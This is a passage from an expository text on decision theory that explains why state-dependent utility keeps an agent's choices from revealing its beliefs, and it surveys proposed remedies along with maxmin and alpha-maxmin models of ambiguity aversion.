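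An observer can tell that the cautious husband's bets cannot be read as beliefs, because his preference between two bets can reverse when the prize changes. Take an event that can happen only if the operation succeeds and to which he gives a probability of 0.1. With a prize of $100, a bet on this event is worth 0.1 · 100 = 10 to him, and a bet on the operation failing is worth 0.5 · √100 = 5. With a prize of $9, the values are 0.9 and 1.5, so his preference reverses, which violates P4. An observer can also tell this about the husband who renounces worldly goods, because he would rather bet on something impossible than on the operation failing.

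Mr. Smith's choices show no such sign if he would enjoy everything half as much after a failed procedure. Suppose he thinks success and failure equally likely, and a prize is worth x to him if the procedure succeeds. A bet on success is then worth 0.5x to him and a bet on failure 0.25x. This holds for every prize, so he bets exactly like a man who thinks success twice as likely as failure and whose tastes would not change. Baccelli adds that Mr. Smith might be a surgeon who knows the procedure, and that his wife might want his opinion before agreeing to it. If she hires a decision theorist to infer his probability of success from his bets, the theorist will report 2/3, although Mr. Smith believes it is 1/2.

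Savage replied that the consequences needed a fuller description. Fifty dollars with a living wife and fifty dollars with a dead one are different consequences, and the theory does not require Mr. Smith to value them equally. This reply has some merit, because if a consequence includes everything he cares about, it is hard to see how its value could still depend on the state.

But the fuller descriptions create the same problem as the refreshing swim where there is no water, because Savage's theorem now requires an act that gives Mr. Smith "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even in states where the operation fails. Savage accepted this, and said he could contemplate the wife dying in the medical sense and yet being restored to her husband in good health. But an observer can't offer Mr. Smith that bet. Baccelli also objects that describing the options this way rules out state-dependent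 utility from the start. P3 and P4 were meant to be conditions an agent could violate, and insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money to someone depends on their health.

### Dollars and yen

The problem can also arise when the agent, unlike Mr. Smith, has no strong feelings about the subject of the bet. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, 1990) gives an example in which only money is at stake, in two currencies.

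Suppose that tomorrow a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen, and the agent does not know which. The agent is indifferent between receiving $1 if the rate is 100, $1 if the rate is 125 and $1 if the rate is 150. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the agent at every rate concludes that the agent assigns each rate a probability of 1/3.

A second observer works in yen. In yen, the agent is indifferent between 100 yen at the first rate, 125 at the second and 150 at the third. If a yen is worth the same to the agent at every rate, and twice as many yen are worth twice as much, the probabilities must satisfy

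100 · p₁ = 125 · p₂ = 150 · p₃,

which gives about 0.405, 0.324 and 0.270.

The two observers agree about every choice the agent makes, and its choices satisfy Savage's axioms in either currency. They disagree about which payments are constant. An act that pays $1 at every exchange rate is constant in dollars, but it pays three different sums in yen. So assuming that utility does not depend on the state does not determine the agent's probabilities until someone specifies whether it is the utility of a dollar or of a yen that stays constant. If the agent cares about what its money will buy, the observer must know how prices in each country move with the exchange rate and which goods the agent wants, and choices between sums of money reveal neither.

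### What the choices still determine

The recipe cannot give zero probability to a state that affects the agent's choices. If the agent cares whether it gets $100 or nothing when it rains, every representation must give rain a positive probability.

A state that never affects an agent's choices may still have a positive probability. Suppose an agent is uncertain between rain, snow and dry weather, and its choices never depend on what it would receive in snow. Savage calls such a state null and gives it a probability of zero. But the agent may think snow quite likely and expect to be so miserable in it that no payment would matter. Baccelli points out that an observer cannot tell from choices whether a state has a probability of zero or a utility that is the same for every consequence. The observer can fit the same choices by giving snow any probability below one and scaling down the other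 two probabilities.

The observer learns only one thing about the agent's beliefs, which is that it gives positive probability to every event on which its choices depend. The observer can't tell which events the agent thinks are more likely than others.

In states that are not null, the choices reveal more about utility than about probability. For both Ann and Ben, the utility of $45 lies six tenths of the way from that of $0 to that of $100, in rain and in dry weather. Within each state, the rescaling preserves the order of consequences and the ranking of utility differences between them. It also preserves the usual measure of risk aversion, which depends only on how sharply the utility curve bends relative to its slope. In null states, a quite different utility would fit the choices equally well.

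Baccelli concludes that choices of this kind essentially identify the agent's desires but leave its beliefs essentially unidentified. He says most decision theorists see nothing more to measure about utility unless they also want to find the probabilities or compare utilities between people. That is true of utility in their narrow sense, but whether $100 would mean less to Mr. Smith after his wife's death is an ordinary question about what he values, and we can't answer it from his bets any more than we can tell what he believes.

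### When probabilities vary with the act

So far, the agent's probabilities have been the same for every act. That may be wrong for an agent who can influence the state. If a manager takes a bonus tied to profits, she may work harder, which makes high profits more likely, though she would rather avoid the extra effort. Economists call such situations moral hazard.

P2, the sure-thing principle, excludes many agents whose probabilities vary with the act. For example, an agent that follows maxmin expected utility in effect judges each act by the probability that gives that act the lowest expected utility, so it can violate P2. But if the agent's utility also varies with the act, the two variations may cancel, as Baccelli illustrates with two acts.

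| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $49 | $25 | $1 |
| g | $2 | $2 | $32 |

Suppose an agent assigns the three states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and its utility equals the number of dollars it receives. Then it values f the same as a sure $25, and g the same as a sure $8.

Now consider an agent whose probabilities are 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35 if it takes f, and whose utility is then the square root of the money. The expected utility of f is

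(12 · 7 + 17 · 5 + 6 · 1) / 35 = 5,

which is the utility of $25. If this agent takes g, its probabilities are 0, 1/2 and 1/2 and its utility is the logarithm of the money to base 2. The expected utility of g is 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 5 = 3, which is the utility of $8. Both agents value f at $25 and g at $8. Baccelli shows how to construct such a combination for other acts, so that an agent who ranks acts by these sure sums is indistinguishable from one with a single probability and utility.

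The numbers for f fit the manager's story. Her effort raises the probability of the best result from 0.2 to about 0.34, and the flatter utility function reflects the disutility of that effort. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) accordingly rejects the common view that an agent who influences the events she bets on cannot fit Savage's framework.

This removes most of what the choices seemed to reveal about utility. The utility function is a straight line for one agent and a curve for the other, so the choices no longer identify even the agent's attitude to risk. An observer can also combine the two kinds of rescaling and choose a different set of factors a(s) for each act. Many of these mathematical possibilities don't describe a plausible person, but an observer who dismisses them for that reason is relying on an assumption about people that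 doesn't come from the choices.

### Probability and desirability in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory has no separate consequences whose utility could vary with the state, but the rescaling by 1 + c times desirability still leaves the agent's probabilities open. Let P(X) be the probability of a proposition X and V(X) its desirability, on a scale where a proposition that is certain to be true has desirability 0. The rescaled pair is

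P′(X) = P(X) · (1 + c · V(X))  and  V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + c · V(X))

This preserves the agent's ranking because V/(1 + cV) rises whenever V rises, as long as 1 + cV stays positive. It also preserves the theory's main rule, that the desirability of "X or Y" is the probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of X and Y when they cannot both be true. Under this rule, P(X) · V(X) adds up over exclusive propositions, just as P(X) does. P′ is the sum of P(X) and c times this product, so it adds up too, and a certain proposition still has probability 1. The product of probability and desirability is the same as before, so the averaging rule still holds.

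The observer has much less freedom here than in Savage's framework, where the factor for each state was arbitrary. A single number c now fixes all the factors, and two equally desirable propositions get the same factor, so the observer can identify the ratio of their probabilities.

The choice of c can still greatly change the relative probabilities of propositions that differ in desirability. Suppose the earlier agent, who gives rain a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of −0.7, has desirabilities ranging from −1 to 1. Then c can be any number strictly between −1 and 1, and the probability of rain can be anything between 0.09 and 0.51. With c = −0.98, rain has a probability of about 0.506 and is more likely than dry weather, so the agent's preferences do not determine which of the two it considers more likely.

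Uniqueness returns when desirability has no upper or lower limit, because 1 + cV must stay positive. Without an upper limit, any negative c makes 1 + cV negative for some proposition, and without a lower limit, any positive c does the same. That leaves only c = 0, which changes nothing. If desirability is limited on even one side, some other values of c are allowed. Unlimited desirability in both directions is a strong assumption about an agent's values, and no finite number of choices could show that an agent satisfies it.

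### Is the usual probability a convention?

Savage's method would assign Ben a probability of 0.5 for rain. Whether this is a mistake depends on what one takes a probability to be. The case for treating the state-independent probability as a convention has three premises:

1. The only work a probability does is to account, together with a utility, for the agent's choices.
2. Ann's numbers and Ben's numbers account for the same choices equally well.
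3. When two descriptions do the same work equally well, neither is more correct, and the theorist may use the simpler one.

If all three are true, the observer has nothing more to find. Asking whether an agent with these preferences really has Ann's probability or Ben's would be like asking whether the temperature is really 20°C or 68°F. The best argument for this position is that predicting the agent's choices between acts requires only the products P(s) · u(x), which the choices identify, so any further fact about how each product divides into belief and value would never affect a bet.

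Everyone accepts premise 2 for choices between acts, so the dispute concerns premises 1 and 3. The strongest case against premise 1 involves two surgeons who would place identical bets on Mrs. Smith's operation. One thinks it has a 2/3 chance of success and would be unmoved by her death. The other thinks the chance is 1/2 and would enjoy life half as much without her. Mrs. Smith wants to know what each surgeon thinks her chances are, and the right answers differ. Ann and Ben differ in a similar way, because Ann would be more surprised by rain than Ben would, whereas two temperature scales only describe the same temperatures in different units.

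A defender of the convention can reply that surprise and spoken advice are also behaviour, and that an observer interested in them should record them. This is fair, but it gives up premise 1 by admitting that the probability helps explain something besides choices between acts. Baccelli responds similarly to those who say that predicting behaviour is enough. He grants that the state-independent description usually predicts as well as any other, but says this is irrelevant to someone who wants to know the agent's beliefs. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* also holds that representations which determine the same preferences are not always psychologically equivalent, and uses state-dependent utility as one of its test cases.

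Premise 3 also has problems. In the currency example, each description uses a single utility function, one for dollars and the other for yen, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either. Baccelli adds that theorists usually appeal to simplicity to keep an assumption that is important to their theory and only roughly true. Economists do not need state-independent utility for most purposes, and he thinks they rely on it here because the betting method would fail without it. Karni also calls the assumption a convention, but as a criticism, because it cannot be tested within Savage's framework. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* calls it poor scholarship to impose such a restriction for mathematical elegance.

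The convention can also lead to wrong predictions once the agent does more than bet. Karni describes an employer who knows all of a worker's preferences before new information arrives and revises them correctly by Bayes' rule afterwards. The employer's incentive contract can still fail if the employer has ascribed the wrong probability to the worker.

For example, suppose we replace rain with the event that a firm meets its sales target, and keep Ann's and Ben's probabilities and utilities for money. Neither cares about the target for its own sake, and the firm offers each of them $100 if it meets the target. Extra effort would raise the chance of meeting it by 0.1. This would raise Ann's expected utility by 0.1 · 1 = 0.1 and Ben's by 0.1 · 0.625 = 0.0625. If the effort itself lowers each one's utility by 0.08, only Ann will make it. An employer who knew only how they bet, and assumed that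 money is worth the same to Ben whether or not the firm meets its target, would expect both to make the effort.

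## Ways to recover beliefs when utility depends on the state

An agent's bets reveal only the product of probability and utility in each state. To separate the two, an observer must learn either how much more a prize is worth to the agent in one state than in another, or something about the agent's probabilities that ordinary bets do not show. Economists have looked for this information in answers to hypothetical questions, in the agent's power to influence the state, in how often its choices change as information arrives, and in bets on a second, related event.

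### Hypothetical preferences

Karni and the economist David Schmeidler ask the agent to rank lotteries whose outcomes include the state, such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Each lottery fixes the chances of success and failure, so the agent's own view of those chances should not affect the ranking. As Baccelli explains, the ranking therefore gives the utility of each sum of money in each state, all on one scale. Dividing the products of probability and utility found from ordinary bets by these utilities gives the probabilities.

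In the version of the example where Mr. Smith would enjoy money half as much without his wife, $100 after a successful operation counts twice as much in his bets as $100 after a failed one. The observer assigns a utility of 0 to the worst outcome, "$0 and the operation has failed", and 1 to the best, "$100 and the operation has succeeded". For each other outcome, the observer asks Mr. Smith what chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst would be equally good. He might give the following answers.

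| Outcome for certain | Equally good chance of the best outcome |
|---|---|
| $0 and the operation has failed | 0 |
| $100 and the operation has failed | 0.1 |
| $0 and the operation has succeeded | 0.8 |
| $100 and the operation has succeeded | 1 |

So $100 adds 0.1 to his utility after a failure and 0.2 after a success. If P is his true probability of success, his bets imply that 0.2 · P = 2 · 0.1 · (1 − P), which gives P = 1/2 rather than the 2/3 inferred from his bets alone.

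The answers can also explain why an agent disregards a state when betting. Suppose Mr. Smith's bets never depend on what he would receive after a failure. If he says money would still matter to him then, he must give failure a probability of zero. If he says it wouldn't matter, the probability he gives failure remains unknown.

The theorem assumes that, within each state, Mr. Smith ranks lotteries over money the same way in his bets and in his hypothetical answers. It also relies on comparisons nobody could observe as choices. To value "$100 and the operation has failed", he had to compare the certainty of his wife's death with a 10% chance of her survival. Baccelli points out that an expected utility maximiser acts on one belief at a time, so it never chooses between options that come with conflicting beliefs.

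A choice between two lotteries is easier to interpret when both have the same stated chance of success, because the agent can say what it would choose if it held that belief. Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind (1983) used only comparisons of this kind, but Baccelli cites a proof by Karni and Philippe Mongin (2000) that such comparisons do not determine a unique probability. The agent's answers under one stated probability again depend only on products of probability and utility, so we cannot tell from them whether the agent has replaced its own belief with the stated one.

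Relying on hypothetical answers gives up part of the aim of grounding belief in behaviour. Baccelli stresses that the observer still never asks for the belief itself, and infers it partly from real bets that the agent is ready to act on. But the bets cannot check how the answers compare the value of money between states, which is the part that matters most. Suppose Mr. Smith exaggerates how much he would enjoy money after his wife's death, so that $100 appears to add 0.15 instead of 0.1. The observer will then infer that he gives success a probability of 0.6. If he exaggerates in the same proportion for every sum, his answers will still agree with his bets within each state, and nothing will reveal the mistake.

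Karni and Mongin replied by asking whether ordinary preferences are immune to the objections raised against hypothetical ones, since Savage's theorem needs preferences about acts such as making a good omelette with a rotten egg. That is a fair criticism of Savage, but an observer who uses bets for money can avoid such acts. To use the method of hypothetical preferences, the observer would still have to ask Mr. Smith to compare his wife's death with her survival.

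### Agents who can influence the state

In Karni's later theory, the agent chooses a bet together with an action that changes the probabilities of the states. An agent could really make these choices, and they can distinguish Ann from Ben. In the earlier example, Ann gave the firm a 0.5 chance of meeting its sales target and Ben gave it a 0.8 chance, and extra effort by either would raise the chance by 0.1. The table shows how much a $100 prize adds to each agent's expected utility.

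| When the prize arrives | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Target met, no extra effort | 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 | 0.8 · 0.625 = 0.5 |
| Target missed, no extra effort | 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 | 0.2 · 2.5 = 0.5 |
| Target met, extra effort | 0.6 · 1 = 0.6 | 0.9 · 0.625 = 0.5625 |
| Target missed, extra effort | 0.4 · 1 = 0.4 | 0.1 · 2.5 = 0.25 |

An observer can work out these totals, up to a common unit, from choices between options such as "extra effort, and $100 if the firm meets its target" and "no extra effort, and $45 in any case". The unpleasantness of the effort doesn't prevent this, because it lowers the value of every bet that comes with effort by the same amount.

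Let m be the utility that $100 adds when the firm meets its target and n the utility it adds when the firm misses. Dividing each total by m or n gives a probability, and the two probabilities for each action must add up to one. For Ben, this means that

0.5/m + 0.5/n = 1  and  0.5625/m + 0.25/n = 1.

The only solution is m = 0.625 and n = 2.5, so Ben's probability of meeting the target without extra effort is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Ann's totals give m = n = 1 and a probability of 0.5. If effort were impossible, the observer would have only the first equation, which many values of m and n satisfy. With three states, the observer would need a third action that changes the probabilities in a different way.

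Karni's theory requires the observer to see the agent's actions, while Drèze's earlier theory requires seeing only the bets. Drèze's example, which Baccelli retells, is an archer who bets on his own shots. Suppose he hits the target with a chance of 0.7 if he tries and can always miss on purpose. A coin toss will decide whether he gets $100 for a hit or for a miss. If he sees the toss before shooting, his chance of winning is (0.7 + 1)/2 = 0.85. If the toss comes after the shot, his chance is 0.5 whatever he does. An agent who couldn't influence the result would have no reason to care about the order, so the archer's preference for an early toss shows that he can. His bets then reflect different probabilities depending on whether they mostly reward hits or misses, and this supplies the additional equations.

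Both theories have limits. Drèze assumes that the agent finds no action more unpleasant than another, which rules out effort the agent dislikes. Baccelli argues that influence is not enough to identify beliefs in general. The equations for Ben fail if the effort also tires him so much that he enjoys his prize less, because m and n then differ between the two actions. Influence also cannot identify Mr. Smith's belief about his wife's operation, which he cannot affect, or anyone's belief about an event that has already happened.

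The observer can sometimes supply the influence instead. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, considers the common finding that Democrats and Republicans report very different probabilities for the same election result. Suppose a Democrat reports her probability of a Democratic win, and a more accurate report gives her a better chance of a fixed prize. If she would value the prize more after a win, she does best to overstate her probability, because this raises her chance of getting the prize if the Democrats win.

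To detect this, the observer offers her two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings both the prize and a donation to the Democratic campaign, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only the prize and tails only the donation. The donation makes a Democratic win more likely, so if the prize is worth more to her after a win, she will prefer to receive the two together. Choosing the first toss shows that her report was too high, choosing the second shows that it was too low, and indifference shows that it was accurate. The observer needs to know only that the donation raises her probability of a win. However, the test reveals only the direction of her error, not its size.

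### How often choices change

Karni's proof that new evidence cannot separate Ann from Ben is about their choices after a given piece of evidence arrives. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, instead uses how often an agent makes each choice over many decisions.

Suppose a forecast comes on 80% of days before rain and on 40% of days before dry weather. Ann and Ben make the same choices after hearing it. But Ann, whose probability of rain is 0.5, expects to hear it on 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 60% of days, and Ben, whose probability is 0.8, expects to hear it on 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 72%. Now suppose an agent bets on rain only when it has heard the forecast, and does so on 60% of days. If P is its probability of rain, then 0.8 · P + 0.4 · (1 − P) = 0.6, so P = 0.5. The observer can find P without hearing the forecasts, and can then work out the agent's utilities from its bets.

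This calculation uses one source of information whose reliability the observer knows. Lu shows that the observer doesn't need to know the reliability if they can watch the agent choose under two sources, one strictly more informative than the other.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's expectations match the actual frequencies. If Ann and Ben live in the same town, they hear the forecast equally often, so the observer would attribute the same belief to both and be wrong about at least one of them. Lu applies the method to hiring, loan approvals and medical advice, where one person makes many similar decisions. An observer cannot collect such frequencies for a single event such as the next presidential election.

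### Tsakas's proxy method

In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) proposes a method that works for a single event the agent cannot influence. In his example, a man paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome may or may not recover within a year. His wife's utility rises in proportion to money in either case, but a dollar is worth more to her if he recovers. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar were worth the same to her either way, her indifference would mean that she gave recovery a probability of 0.9.

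Suppose the husband now enters a trial that gives him a 50% chance of getting a new drug and otherwise a placebo. His wife knows the odds but not which he got. His treatment serves as a proxy, a second uncertain fact related to the one of interest. A proxy must meet four conditions.

| Condition | General meaning | In the trial |
|---|---|---|
| No conditional stake | Once the original state is fixed, the value of money to the agent does not depend on the proxy. | If he recovers, a dollar is worth the same to her whether he had the drug or the placebo, and likewise if he does not. |
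| Uninformative event | Some event about the proxy would leave the agent with the belief it would have held without the proxy. | Learning that he had the placebo would tell her nothing about his recovery. |
| Known chances | The agent's overall probabilities for the proxy match publicly known ones. | She gives the drug a probability of 0.5. |
| Linear independence | The agent's beliefs about the proxy given each state are not weighted sums of one another. | She thinks the drug more likely if he recovers than if he does not. |

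The observer asks her how likely it is that he had the drug, supposing that he recovers, and asks again supposing that he stays paralysed. She will be paid only for the answer whose supposition comes true, and the payment will depend on that answer's accuracy. She is therefore paid for the first answer only if he recovers. The extra value a dollar has for her then multiplies every possible payment for that answer equally, so it gives her no reason to distort the answer.

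Suppose she answers 0.8 for recovery and 0.4 for paralysis. If R is her probability of recovery during the trial, her answers must average to the known chance of getting the drug:

0.8 · R + 0.4 · (1 − R) = 0.5.

This gives R = 0.25, and the observer can then fill in the probability of every combination.

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.75 · 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.50 |
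| Placebo | 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.75 · 0.6 = 0.45 | 0.50 |

Her probability that he recovers, given that he had the placebo, is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. Since she learns nothing about his recovery from the placebo, this is also the probability she would have without the trial. This probability and her indifference about the insurance imply that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. An observer who found such an extreme ratio in practice might well doubt her answers before accepting it.

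Tsakas proves that if the first three conditions hold, the method identifies the agent's belief if and only if the fourth also holds. The proof covers any finite number of states, but the proxy must have at least as many values as there are states. The method does not work for a state in which the agent does not care about money, because no payment there can reward an accurate answer. It would fail with the election expert who would not care about any payoff if the candidate won.

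The choice of uninformative event can change the result. Suppose the proxy is a gene that half of all men carry and that affects recovery, and the wife again answers 0.8 and 0.4. The belief of interest is now the one she holds without knowing whether her husband has the gene, so the result is 0.25 instead of 0.10.

### How far to trust a proxy

If the observer grants the first condition, they can test the fourth by checking whether the agent's answers differ enough between states. Choices cannot confirm the other three conditions, but they can sometimes refute them. If the wife had answered 0.8 and 0.6, her answers could not have averaged 0.5 under any probability of recovery, so at least one assumption would have been false.

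Tsakas compares proxies to instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces a doubtful assumption about one variable with a more plausible one about another. The wife plainly has a stake in her husband's recovery, but it is much easier to believe that his treatment makes no difference to what a dollar is worth to her once she knows whether he has recovered. Even this assumption could fail, for example if the drug had side effects that were expensive to treat. It would still hold if she were merely sadder to learn that he had not received the drug, because a fixed amount of sadness does not change the value of a dollar.

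A proxy that is only slightly related to the state magnifies errors, as a weak instrument does. In the trial, an answer of 0.45 instead of 0.40 for paralysis would reduce her estimated belief in recovery from 0.10 to about 0.06. If her answers had been 0.52 for recovery and 0.48 for paralysis, the estimate would have been 0.48, and changing the paralysis answer to 0.49 would have reduced it to 0.32. The questions are also hard because she must reason backwards from a recovery to its possible cause. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) suggests using separate data to correct for people who do not follow Bayes' rule.

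If no suitable proxy exists, an observer can try to build one. In Tsakas's design, experts predict whether the husband will recover. The observer puts a green ball in an urn for each prediction of recovery and a red ball for each prediction of paralysis, then adds equal numbers of green and red balls that represent no prediction. Someone draws a ball. The wife learns its colour, say green, and what share of the green balls represent real predictions. The proxy is whether the drawn ball represents a real prediction. She has to believe the experts' predictions carry some information, but the observer doesn't need to know how accurate she thinks they are.

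In this design, the observer would at least have to hide the number of added balls from her. Suppose there are ten experts and ten added balls, and she hears that seven of the twelve green balls represent real predictions. If she also knows how many balls the observer added, she can work out that seven of the ten experts predicted recovery. That would change her belief even if the drawn ball represented no prediction, so no event would be uninformative.

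### Whether choices can be enough

Baccelli argued in 2017 that, for an agent with no influence over the state, any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. Theories that use hypothetical preferences fit this thesis, as do those in which Mr. Smith compares one bet given that the operation succeeds with another given that it fails. The thesis doesn't cover the theories of Drèze and Karni that depend on influence. But Lu and Tsakas use only choices, and their agents need no influence over the state.

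Baccelli's hardest case is a husband whose utility for x dollars is x, −x, √x or −√x, depending on which of four events occurs. Baccelli doubted that choices could ever reveal the husband's beliefs, because the husband's preferences in different states have too little in common to compare. The proxy method does not compare money across states, so it could recover his beliefs if a suitable proxy existed.

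The rescaling argument still applies to the enlarged set of states. An observer could give the wife a 0.5 probability of recovery during the trial, keep her answers of 0.8 and 0.4, and adjust her utilities to fit every choice she makes. Her probability that her husband had the drug would then be 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.6. The observer can reject this description only by assuming that she believes the announced 50% chance. The observer cannot confirm that assumption from her bets on the treatment, because her stake in his recovery affects them too.

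Baccelli's thesis is too strong as he stated it, but a weaker version is true. The observer needs something that the observer cannot verify from choices, but it may be an assumption about the agent instead of an extra preference. Some of these assumptions are much more reasonable than others. For example, most people would more readily accept that the wife believes the stated odds of a randomised trial than that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not her husband recovers.

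In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) later argued that, under some assumptions, choices can identify beliefs even when the agent has no influence. He also argued that the problem is less severe for agents who do not maximise expected utility. The equations for Ben suggest why. An agent that follows maxmin expected utility with probabilities of rain from 0.3 to 0.6 uses 0.3 to value an act that pays more in rain and 0.6 to value one that pays more in dry weather. The observer therefore gets two equations from its bets, as from Ben's with and without extra effort, and can solve them for the value of a prize in each state. This works only if the observer knows that the agent follows this rule. Tsakas notes that the problem persists under some other alternatives to expected utility.

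## How far choices fix a set of probabilities for an ambiguity-averse agent

Some agents make choices that fit no single probability, even when a prize is worth the same to them in every state. Economists often describe such an agent by a set of probabilities and a rule for using it. This creates a new version of the problem of Ann and Ben, because a cautious agent with a narrow set can make exactly the same choices as a less cautious agent with a wide one.

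### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are green or blue in a proportion the agent does not know. The agent first chooses between a bet that pays $10 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and one that pays $10 if it is green. It then chooses between a bet that pays $10 if the ball is green or blue and one that pays $10 if it is red or blue. People typically prefer to bet on red in the first choice and on green or blue in the second.

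Suppose such a person has a single probability, with r, g and b as the chances of the three colours. The first choice implies that r > g. The second implies that g + b > r + b, so g > r, which contradicts the first.

State-dependent utility cannot explain the pattern either. Let R, G and B be the expected utility added by a $10 payment on a red, green or blue ball. Each is the probability of drawing that color times the utility gained from the $10 when that color is drawn. The two choices would require R > G and G + B > R + B, which is the same contradiction. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in paying $10 on blue instead of nothing, so the choices violate P2, the sure-thing principle.

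In both choices, people take the bet whose chance of winning they know. Economists call uncertainty without known chances ambiguity, and an agent that tends to avoid it ambiguity-averse. *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) describes an experiment by Craig Fox and Amos Tversky with 90 pedestrians on the Berkeley campus. On average, the pedestrians were willing to pay about $41 for two opposite bets on the temperature in San Francisco and about $25 for two such bets on Istanbul, a city they knew less well. In some other experiments, people have preferred the ambiguous bet.

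### Maxmin expected utility

An agent that follows maxmin expected utility has a set C of probabilities and values an act f at

V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) · u(f(s)).

Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, fits Ellsberg's choices with the set of all probabilities that give red 1/3 and green anything from 1/6 to 1/2. If $10 has utility 1 and $0 has utility 0, the bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on green is worth 1/6. The bet on green or blue is worth 2/3, but the bet on red or blue is worth 1/2, because blue's probability could be as low as 1/6.

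In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule, using Anscombe and Aumann's acts. They kept a complete, transitive ranking but weakened independence, so that mixing two acts with the same third act must preserve the agent's preference only when the third act gives the same lottery in every state. They also assumed that an agent who is indifferent between two acts likes an even mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, an even mixture of the bets on green and blue gives a half chance of $10 whichever of those two colours comes up, so the agent's chance of winning doesn't depend on the ratio of green to blue.

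Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent who satisfies their axioms follows maxmin expected utility, and that exactly one closed, convex set of probabilities represents its preferences. A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set includes all weighted averages of its members. Without convexity, the set would not be unique. An agent that considers only 0.3 and 0.6 as possible chances of rain chooses exactly like one that also considers everything in between, because a weighted average of two expected utilities is never below the lower one.

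If the observer knows that the agent uses maxmin, the observer can work out the set from how the agent values acts. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a $100 bet on rain and a 0.35 chance of $100. Then every probability in the set gives rain at least 0.35, and at least one gives it exactly 0.35. If the agent values a $100 bet on dry weather equally, the probabilities of rain in the set run from 0.35 to 0.65. With more states, the observer can use each act to rule out every probability that would give the act a lower expected utility than the agent's value for it. The remaining probabilities make up the set.

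With three states, the observer also needs acts with more than two prizes. Siniscalchi considers an agent whose probabilities form a disc around equal chances for the three states. If the disc has a radius of 0.2, the observer can learn from bets on events only that the set lies inside a hexagon enclosing the disc. An act with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0 in the three states has a lowest expected utility of about 0.36 over the disc and 0.34 over the hexagon, so the agent's choice between this act and a 0.35 chance of the best prize would distinguish the two sets.

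### The same choices from different intervals

Gilboa and Schmeidler's uniqueness result holds only among maxmin representations. A more general rule, which dates back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, also considers the best case. An agent that follows alpha-maxmin values an act at

V(f) = α · (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) · (highest expected utility),

where both expected utilities come from the same set of probabilities. Maxmin is the case α = 1. Economists often interpret the set as the ambiguity the agent perceives and alpha as its attitude to that ambiguity.

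Suppose the agent's probabilities of rain run from l to h, and an act has utility x in rain and y in dry weather. If x is at least as great as y, the act does worst at l and best at h. Its value is then

V = w · x + (1 − w) · y, where w = α · l + (1 − α) · h.

If y is greater, the act does worst at h and best at l, and its value is

V = W · x + (1 − W) · y, where W = α · h + (1 − α) · l.

The agent's choices therefore depend only on its utilities and the two numbers w and W. Three different agents have w = 0.35 and W = 0.65. The table shows how they value a $100 bet on rain and an act that pays $45 in rain and $100 in dry weather, using the same utilities for money as before.

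| Alpha | Probabilities of rain | Bet on rain: lowest and highest | Value | $45 in rain, $100 in dry weather: lowest and highest | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.74 and 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 0.875 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.72 and 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.68 and 0.92 | 0.74 |

Adding and subtracting the formulas for w and W shows what the observer can still learn:

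w + W = l + h  and  W − w = (2α − 1) · (h − l).

The choices identify the midpoint of the interval, here 0.5, and the product of its width and 2α − 1, here 0.3. The value of α can be anything from 0.65 to 1, and at 0.65 the interval runs from 0 to 1. So an agent that rules out no probability of rain can make the same choices as one with α = 1 that is sure the probability lies between 0.35 and 0.65.

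When alpha is one half, the second product is zero for any width, so w and W both equal the midpoint. An agent with this alpha and any interval centred on 0.5 therefore chooses as if it maximised expected utility with a 0.5 probability of rain, and the observer would see no sign of ambiguity.

The observer is in the same position with rules other than alpha-maxmin. Ghirardato and colleagues show that if an agent satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms other than the preference for mixtures, a single number for each event determines how the agent values every bet on that event. With two states, every act is in effect a bet on one of them, so two numbers determine all the agent's choices between acts.

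### Three or more states

With more states, the choices contain much more information about the set, but they usually still leave alpha open. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective Rationality Foundations for (Dynamic) α-MEU*, describe exactly which combinations are equivalent for any finite number of states. Leave aside agents whose set contains only one probability. Suppose that one agent's alpha is α₁ and another's is α₂, with α₂ the larger and both above one half. They rank all acts alike if and only if they have the same utility, up to positive affine rescaling, and the first agent's set is an expansion of the second's by the factor

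k = (α₁ + α₂ − 1) / (2α₁ − 1).

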